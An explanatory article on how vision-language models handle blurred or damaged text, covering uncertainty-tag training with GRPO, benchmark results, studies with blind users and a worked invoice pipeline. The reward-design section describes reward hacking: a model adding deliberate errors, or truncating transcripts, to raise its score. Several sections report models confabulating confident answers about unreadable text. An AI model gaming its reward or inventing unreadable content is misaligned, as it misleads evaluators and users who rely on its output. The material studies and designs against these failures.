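This stage alone isn't enough, because ordinary fine-tuning scores one token at a time. A misplaced closing tag can ruin the marking of a long passage but counts as only one wrong token. GRPO scores the finished transcript instead.

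### A reward that makes errors cost something

Let *e* be the edit distance between the transcript and the true text as a share of their length, so that 1 − *e* is accuracy. *F* measures how well the tags match the errors. It combines precision *P*, the share of tagged words that are wrong, and recall *R*, the share of wrong words that have a tag:

*F* = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

This version of the F-score gives more weight to precision, so unnecessary tags cost the model more than missed errors do. For a transcript of about the right length, the reward is:

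reward = (1 − *e*) + 0.9 × *e* × *F*

If *e* is 0.1 and the tags are useless, the reward is 0.90. With perfect tags, it rises to 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.99. A transcript with no errors gets a reward of 1.00, so correcting an error is still worth slightly more than tagging it.

With a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, a transcript with perfect tags would earn (1 − *e*) + *e* = 1 however many errors it contained, and a model with imperfect tags could raise its score by making mistakes on purpose. For example, if the model made 10 errors on a page of 100 words and tagged five of them, it could add 10 deliberate errors and tag them all.

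| Transcript | *F* | Reward with weight 0.9 | Reward with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors, 5 tagged | 0.83 | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| 20 errors, 15 tagged | 0.94 | 0.969 | 0.988 |

Because the model makes these errors deliberately, it can easily tag them. With a weight of 1, they improve *F* enough to outweigh the lost accuracy.

In the ablation with a weight of 1, the final tag F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell to 0.767, compared with 0.839 for the standard version. Comparing the two models by tag F1 alone would have made the one with more mistakes look better.

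A weight of 0.9 doesn't completely remove the incentive to add errors. Adding errors always lowers a model's score if its tags are perfect, but may not if the tags are poor. A page of complete nonsense inside one pair of tags would score 0.90, the same as a page that is 90% correct with no useful tags. The model is probably less likely to learn such tricks if it can already tag some of its real errors when GRPO starts.

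The reward also has a safeguard against leaving text out. Because missing words next to a tag count as tagged errors, a model could transcribe the first 60 words of a 100-word page, tag the last one and skip the rest. That would earn about 0.95, more than a complete transcript with 10 errors and no tags. The full formula therefore halves the tagging term when the lengths of the transcript and the true text differ by a factor of more than 1.3, which lowers the reward in this example to about 0.78. Without this rule, the trained model shortened its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.782.

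### How many errors the tags catch

Guan and colleagues report a tag F1 score of 0.685 with no loss of transcription accuracy. Paper Notes gives these word-level results on Blur-OCR:

| Method | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tags based on entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models combined | 0.491 | 0.826 |
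| InternVL2.5-8B, trained to tag | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to tag | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The fairest comparison for the trained model is probably a method based on entropy, which is high when many different tokens are about equally likely. This approach suits anyone who has token probabilities but can't train a model. *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, a 2025 study of mathematical text, averages entropy over a sliding window to locate errors in transcripts by GPT models. On Blur-OCR, the entropy method had almost the same word accuracy as the trained model but a much lower tag F1, so better reading can't explain why the trained model tagged better.

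The general-purpose models had not been trained on these tags or this kind of damage, and all three have newer successors, so their low scores don't show how well current models would do.

The trained model's recall was 0.620, so it left 38% of the wrong words untagged. Together with its F1 score, this implies a precision of about 0.77. In 1,000 words, the model would make about 161 errors, tag 100 of them and also tag 31 correct words. If a proofreader checked all 131 tagged words and fixed the errors, about 7% of the untagged words would still be wrong. That is much lower than the original 16%, but still too high to treat untagged text as reliable.

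The ablations show how much depends on the first stage of training:

| First stage | Unit used for the reward | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Characters | 0.009 | 0.735 |
| Tags in random places | Characters | 0.298 | 0.752 |
| Tags around wrong words | Characters | 0.300 | 0.830 |
| Tags around wrong characters | Words | 0.685 | 0.839 |

Without the first stage, the model almost never produced a useful tag, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The best version learned precise boundaries from character-level examples and then received a more forgiving reward for whole words. The last two rows differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each change contributed.

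The balance between precision and recall mattered as well. When the reward favoured recall, tag F1 fell to 0.558 and accuracy to 0.814.

### Should a correct guess carry a mark?

The two approaches conflict on the nutrition label if the covered digit really was a 4. Under KIE-HVQA's rule, "54.1g" is still a confabulation because nobody could read the 4 from the image. Under Guan and colleagues' rule, it is a correct transcription, and a tag around the 4 would count as a false alarm.

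| Character in the image | What the model writes | Mark if unreadable | Mark if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | The right character | Yes | No |
| Covered | A wrong character | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | The right character | No | No |
| Clear | A wrong character | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues say KIE-HVQA measures whether a model recognises that the visual evidence is gone. Their own test changed clearly printed letters to see whether models would rewrite them. If a model marks only unreadable characters, it will not flag these rewrites, because the letters are readable.

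Marking errors helps proofreaders, who want to know where a transcript is likely to be wrong, whether the cause is a smudge or a clear digit that the model misread. The training labels are also easy to make, since software can create them by comparing a transcript with the known text.

But this rule can leave the least visible characters unmarked. In the earlier example of a blurred digit, the model's confidence in a 3 rose from 83% to 91% when it had only the context to go on. The model would then be less likely to add an error tag, even though the image contains nothing to read. Across 1,000 such hidden digits, the model would get about 90 wrong, and the reader could not tell that any of the 1,000 were guesses.

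The tags also depend on the model. A model that is better at guessing would tag fewer characters on the same damaged page. Labels based on visibility don't change with the model, so researchers can reuse them, but someone has to decide what a person could see.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, takes a position between the two. It blurs text to create two conditions that look alike but involve different kinds of uncertainty. In one, other parts of the figure reveal the blurred text. For example, the colour of a line might identify a label in the legend, or the values might reveal the units on an axis. Under this benchmark, a capable model should supply the missing text in such cases. GPT-4o proposes what to blur, and human annotators confirm or replace each choice.

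Identifying an unreadable label from a line's colour is better justified than choosing a number because it sounds likely. But even a well-supported inference can mislead someone who needs to know what is written in the document, such as an accountant checking the arithmetic on a receipt.

A single kind of mark therefore can't serve every reader. In documents that people will use as evidence, the model should mark characters that aren't visible, and it can add its guesses separately. Error tags are more useful for correcting a large collection in limited time. A system could provide both by recording whether each character is visible and how likely its transcription is to be right.

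### Damage made by software

Both projects rely on synthetic damage because it gives researchers the true text and the exact position of every change. But a model trained on it may learn to recognise damage made by software, which differs from real damage. Real thermal paper fades unevenly, folds distort whole lines, and glare has no sharp edge. KIE-HVQA damages only the text that answers the question, so the damage itself could show a model where to express doubt.

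The choice of text matters as much as the damage. Blur-OCR uses published books, where grammar and the story help a model guess missing words, and the original model may have seen many of the books in training. Its guesses are more likely to be right here than for amounts or serial numbers. A model that has learned to leave such guesses untagged could be too confident on an invoice.

Guan and some of the same colleagues had used synthetic pages before, in *PreP-OCR* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2025). That system restores damaged images and then corrects the transcript, partly by making the language more consistent. Uncertainty tags are a safer addition for historical documents, because a correction that makes a sentence more natural can also hide that part of it was illegible.

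Training a model on its errors requires knowing the correct text, which real damage can destroy. If a hole in a parish register has removed a name, nobody can check the model's guess without another copy, though human readers can still agree that the name is missing. One solution is to photograph a legible document, then fold it, cover part of it or dim the lights and photograph it again. The text in the second photograph is then known, so a tester can label the same characters both by whether the model misread them and by whether people can read them.

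### Marks that archivists could use

Editors of ancient inscriptions and papyri use the Leiden conventions, a set of marks that dates from the 1930s, to separate what they see in a damaged text from what they infer. The table compares some of these marks with the output of the two trained models.

| State of the text | Leiden conventions | KIE-HVQA | Uncertainty tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged letter that is ambiguous out of context | A dot under the letter | The letter, tagged as partly covered if recognisable | A tag if the reading seems unreliable |
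| Lost letter that the editor can restore | The letter in square brackets | A space or a tag for a hidden character | The guess, with a tag if it seems unreliable |
| Known number of lost letters, no restoration | A dot for each letter, in square brackets | A space or a tag for each hidden character | No separate mark |

KIE-HVQA comes closer to these conventions because it separates damaged letters from lost ones and records how many are missing. But it has no way to offer a restoration, which scholars often want. The uncertainty tags preserve the guess but don't show whether the letter was faint, missing or hard for the model to read.

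The Text Encoding Initiative maintains a widely used standard for digital editions, which has separate markup for unclear text, gaps and text supplied by an editor. Editors can record the reason for a gap and its size. A vision-language model may be unable to give the right reason, because a letter that is sharp on the page can be illegible in the reduced copy the model receives. The software around the model should therefore compare that copy with the original scan before anyone records the page as damaged.

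Labels from real archives need checking too. *TabletVLM* (2026) trains a model to transcribe cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of ancient Mesopotamia, using both real transcriptions and synthetic tablets. Its "illegible" label covers damaged or unknown signs and also readings that the researchers could not convert to Unicode, the standard set of digital characters. A model that learns this label may therefore mark a clear sign as illegible.

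An archive trying either approach could start with damaged pages its editors have already transcribed. Two editors should first mark the same sample independently, since they may disagree about which letters are visible. The archive can then score lost letters, doubtful readings and restorations separately, and count how often the model presents a restored letter as visible.

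## Handling unreadable images in use

Many people rely on these models because they can't read something like a receipt themselves, so they can't check the model's answer against it as a sighted user could. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 20 blind and low-vision people who each kept a two-week diary between October and December 2024. Participants photographed things with an app, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. The app used GPT-4o, now an old model, and gave it no instructions about poor photos.

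The participants asked 626 questions in 375 conversations, and the researchers judged 549 of them answerable from the photos. The model got 311 of the 549 right (57%) and another 35 partly right. It gave false information in 122 replies (22%) and declined to answer 59 questions (about 11%).

Text caused the most errors. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, the model answered 64 correctly or partly correctly, made errors in 54 and declined 28. It was right on 77% of questions about visual features such as colour, 68% of requests to verify something and 58% of requests to identify something. Its mistakes with text included wrong cooking times and medicine doses, which a listener is unlikely to notice.

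The model mostly declined text questions because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still gave confident-sounding answers. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and their accuracy figures leave out the 77 questions whose photos didn't contain the answer. The 22% figure therefore mainly measures misreadings of visible details and is weak evidence of how often the model confabulated.

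Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who discovered an error at once. One asked whether some cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Another gradually stopped checking answers after the app was repeatedly right. Some high ratings may therefore have come from people who missed an error.

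Blind users check answers by touch or smell, by acting on them, or by asking a sighted person, but touch and smell don't help with a printed dose. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 106 visually impaired people, who often said that they struggled to verify what a model told them. The paper also tested seven open models with questions about things not shown in videos filmed by blind people. The models handled only 8% to 18% of these questions correctly. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the video didn't show enough to tell.

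A working system therefore has to detect unreadable content before it answers the user. The steps below start with the checks that need the fewest resources and end with a person reviewing the hardest cases.

### Check the image before the model runs

Software can use the file's dimensions and the service's size limits to estimate how large the text will be when it reaches the model. This takes very little computation but is a crude filter. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* applied a similar test to 1,475 pages and flagged 492 that would become very narrow if shrunk to 1,024 pixels on the long side. Two people then examined photos and screen captures of those pages at full resolution and found 83 with text they couldn't verify. Rejecting every flagged page would have excluded about five readable pages for each unreadable one, so software should try cropping a flagged page before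 rejecting it.

Vohra and Xu tested a size check on 601 questions about small details in real photos. For both Claude and Gemini, the check missed most of the improvement available from zooming in, perhaps because it assumed that every detail was 16 pixels tall. With Claude, it worked better to split the photo into tiles only after an unsure reply. This came within 1.4 percentage points of always using tiles, with 62% to 70% as many image tokens. The method is less suitable for Gemini, which more often gave a confident wrong answer when a detail was lost.

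A size check also can't detect blur or glare. *Q-Doc* (2025) includes a model prompt for grading a document image from "excellent" to "bad". *RaV-IDP* (2026) proposes sorting pages into classes such as clean, degraded and handwritten, although its first release checks only for skew. A single grade for a whole page doesn't account for what the user wants to know. For example, a shadow over the address doesn't matter if the question is about the total.

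*DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the check depend on the question. The model first checks whether the image is good enough to answer that question. If not, it chooses a repair tool, such as one that removes blur or shadow. It then compares the images before and after the repair, and discards the repair if it made the relevant text harder to read. The table gives average scores on WildDoc, a benchmark of questions about photographed documents.

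| Treatment of the image | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Five repair tools in a fixed order | 63.5 | 79.5 |
| Tools for every fault the model noticed, in a fixed order | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| DocIntent | 71.6 | 84.3 |
| Tools chosen by human experts who knew the question | 72.2 | 84.5 |

Running every tool lowered the scores because repairs can distort text. DocIntent needs no training, but it adds model calls and computation for the repairs. It also relies on the model to recognise when it can't answer, which confabulating models fail to do. The scores don't show whether a repair tool ever turned a smudge into a clear but wrong digit, so the system should keep the original image.

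### Send the detail again at higher resolution

A crop can restore detail that the service removed, provided the original file contains it. Vohra and Xu sent models an overview of each photo with up to nine overlapping tiles, which raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. They also tried a two-call method, in which the model first names the region it needs and then receives that region cropped from the original. This method used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling, did at least as well on Gemini, and came within 2.5 points on Claude.

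Training can make a model better at choosing crops. On pages of rendered text at 72 dots per inch, *FocusVTC* (2026) scored 87.38 with crops, while its underlying model scored 37.40 without them. The crops and related output added an average of 723 tokens to a prompt of 2,154. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) trains a model to request crops only when it can't answer from a small image, so easy questions don't need a second pass.

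Resending the whole page at a higher resolution may not improve accuracy. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) raised page resolution from 144 to 216 dots per inch for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of input tokens hardly changed because the service discarded the extra pixels, and accuracy fell by about two points. However, *Loud and Clear* (2026) found that enlarging a copy that had already lost detail improved accuracy by giving the model more visual tokens for the detail that remained.

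Cropping fails if the model chooses the wrong region. A subtotal can look like the total in a close-up, so the system should send an overview as well. Cropping also doesn't help if the original photo is blurred.

### Ask for another photograph

When De Min and colleagues let open models reply in their own words, the best one made a useful request for a better view in about 11% of cases. Models made useful requests in up to 36% of replies when the problem was image quality.

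Hints led to more requests but not much more success. In the multiple-choice version, they added an average of 1.9 requests per question, but accuracy reached only 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the model kept making requests until the test ended. Some models also chose requests that made no sense for the image, such as rewinding a video when the image was a drawing.

Training with GRPO helped more. De Min and colleagues trained models on two kinds of task and tested them on seven. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy rose from 11.0% to 38.6% when the reward for a valid request was three quarters of that for a correct answer. When the rewards were equal, the model averaged 15.1 requests per question and rarely answered correctly.

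A developer who can't train a model can have it choose from a fixed list of faults, each with an instruction for the user. A table in *Guidelines for External Disturbance Factors in the Use of OCR* (2025) links visible faults to possible causes. White patches, for example, can come from the lighting or the camera. An instruction such as "Move the lamp or tilt the paper" is more useful than "the image is unclear".

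Blind users need instructions they can follow without seeing the screen. One participant in a diary study wanted the app to say that a receipt was upside down and suggest turning it while keeping the phone in place. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for an assistant that may ask for a picture from another angle.

In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell blind photographers which way to move the camera. They cropped part of an object out of each training photo and taught the model to suggest the direction that would bring it back into view. Their best model was 3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o. But the task is hard even for people. Annotators who looked at about 1,400 unanswerable VizWiz questions agreed that moving the camera might fix 291 and probably wouldn't fix 230, but they disagreed about the rest.

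Each new photo takes the user's time, so one or two requests are probably enough. Another photo won't help if the ink has faded, and an archive may no longer have the page.

### Allow "unreadable" in every field

The model must be able to leave a field empty from the first call. Each field should allow a value, a partial value, "unreadable" or "not on the document". The last two need to be separate because a clerk might recover a smudged invoice number but not one that the supplier never printed. Totals that the model calculates from item prices should go in their own field.

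An explicit "unreadable" value is probably better than a bare blank, though the evidence for this step is indirect. The missing-image and fog tests suggest that models can decline more often when the format allows it and the option names the problem. Adding this option won't stop every guess, since Gemini gave confident wrong answers in a test that offered a similar one with every question.

Letting a model leave unreadable fields empty requires no extra call, but it will also leave some legible fields empty. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that telling models to express uncertainty brought only modest gains or made them decline valid questions as well. Software that processes the output can undo the benefit by converting an empty total to zero, so developers should test the whole pipeline.

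### Compare with a second reader

A second program can read the same field, and any disagreement is a reason to check it. This requires another call and works only if the two programs make different mistakes. Two vision-language models that can both see the item prices may infer the same total from them, even if neither can read the total itself. The second model should therefore receive only a crop of the field.

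Conventional OCR is more independent but may fail completely on a bad scan. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) turned documents into 72-dpi grey images with a stamp across each page. When a question-answering system relied on Tesseract's text, its answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244. On pages like these, the two readers would disagree so often that most fields would go to a person.

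Another option is to have one model grade the other's transcription. The prompt in *OCR-Quality* (2025) scores a transcription 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1 if it has small mistakes that don't affect understanding. A judge might give that score to a transcription that reads 41.80 when the true total is 47.80. For amounts, the judge should instead check each digit against the image.

### When the second reader replaces the first

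*BLPR* (Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bolivian licence-plate reader that uses a small vision-language model, Gemma3 4B, as a fallback. A fast detector first looks for each character. Bolivian plates have three or four digits followed by three letters. If the detector finds fewer than six characters, or if its lowest confidence in a character is under 15% of its highest, the system uses Gemma3 4B's reading instead.

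The table shows how closely the output matched the true plates, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Condition | Without the fallback | With the fallback | Share of plates sent to Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.42 | 0.89 | 76% |
| Medium light | 0.87 | 0.92 | 17% |
| Bright light | 0.84 | 0.88 | 19% |
| Nearly frontal view | 0.85 | 0.88 | 14% |
| Steep angle | 0.43 | 0.88 | 74% |

The fallback greatly improved results where the detector was weakest, but raised the average time per plate from 34 to 402 milliseconds. It also changed the errors on low-light plates from mostly missing characters to mostly wrong ones. The published precision and recall imply that, for every 100 characters on these plates, the detector alone got about 38 right and 5 wrong and omitted the rest. With the fallback, the system got about 88 right and 9 wrong and omitted very few.

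A plate with one wrong character looks complete and may belong to someone else, whereas three missing characters are obvious. If errors were random, fewer than half of the seven-character plates in low light would be entirely correct. The share may be higher in practice because errors probably cluster.

The design uses the reader with the stronger language prior when the image is weakest. Gemma3 is prompted to return only the characters, with no option to mark one as illegible. In the earlier tests with dark and foggy images, models' confidence often stayed high after accuracy had collapsed. Auza Banegas and colleagues don't separate invented characters from misread ones, so the amount of confabulation is unknown. They also excluded the most distant plates.

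A police force could keep most of the benefit by adding an "illegible" symbol to the prompt and storing both readings. If the readings differ, a person should check the differing characters against the photo before anyone receives a fine.

### Send the rest to a person

Reviewers need an "unreadable" option too. They can check the paper document, search other records or phone the supplier, but they can't always read the image. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, annotators couldn't verify the text in 83 of the photos and screen captures, even though they could zoom in and had clean versions of the pages.

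People also disagree more about poor images. *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) measured agreement between people rating OCR output, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.68 for clean chat screenshots, 0.59 for photos of labels and receipts, and 0.54 for handwritten or blurry images. When an error would be expensive or dangerous, two people should read the field separately before seeing the model's answer, which could influence how they read a smudge.

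The main drawback of human review is the staff time it takes. The break-even rule can set how certain an answer must be to skip review, provided someone has tested the confidence signal on similar images. But a confident confabulation that passes every check never reaches the reviewer, so someone should also check a random sample of the accepted documents.

### One invoice from photo to payment

Suppose an accounts office receives a 3,000 by 4,000 pixel phone photo of a plumber's invoice. The printed total is 1,346.50. Its digits are 20 pixels tall in the photo, but they are blurred because the phone moved.

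The software calculates that a Claude model with the newer limits would receive digits only 11 pixels tall. It therefore sends the bottom strip of the page at full size, along with an overview. The model reads the supplier's name, the date and the invoice number. For the total, it returns 1,▯46.50, marked "partly unreadable" because of motion blur. The two listed items cost 890.00 and 356.50, so the software records 1,246.50 as a calculated amount and leaves the printed total incomplete.

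The app then tells the employee who sent the photo: "The total at the bottom right is blurred. Rest your phone on something steady and photograph that part again." The second photo is sharp, but a coffee stain covers the second digit of the total. This time the model gives the total as 1,246.50, which matches the item prices. A second model, which receives only a crop of the total, reads 1,846.50.

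Because the readings differ, the software sends the invoice to a clerk, who sees the cropped image before either reading. The clerk can't read the digit and phones the plumber. The plumber's copy shows 1,346.50, including a call-out charge of 100.00 that isn't among the listed items. The clerk enters that amount and records the plumber's copy as the source. If the office had accepted the total that matched the item prices, it would have underpaid by 100.00.
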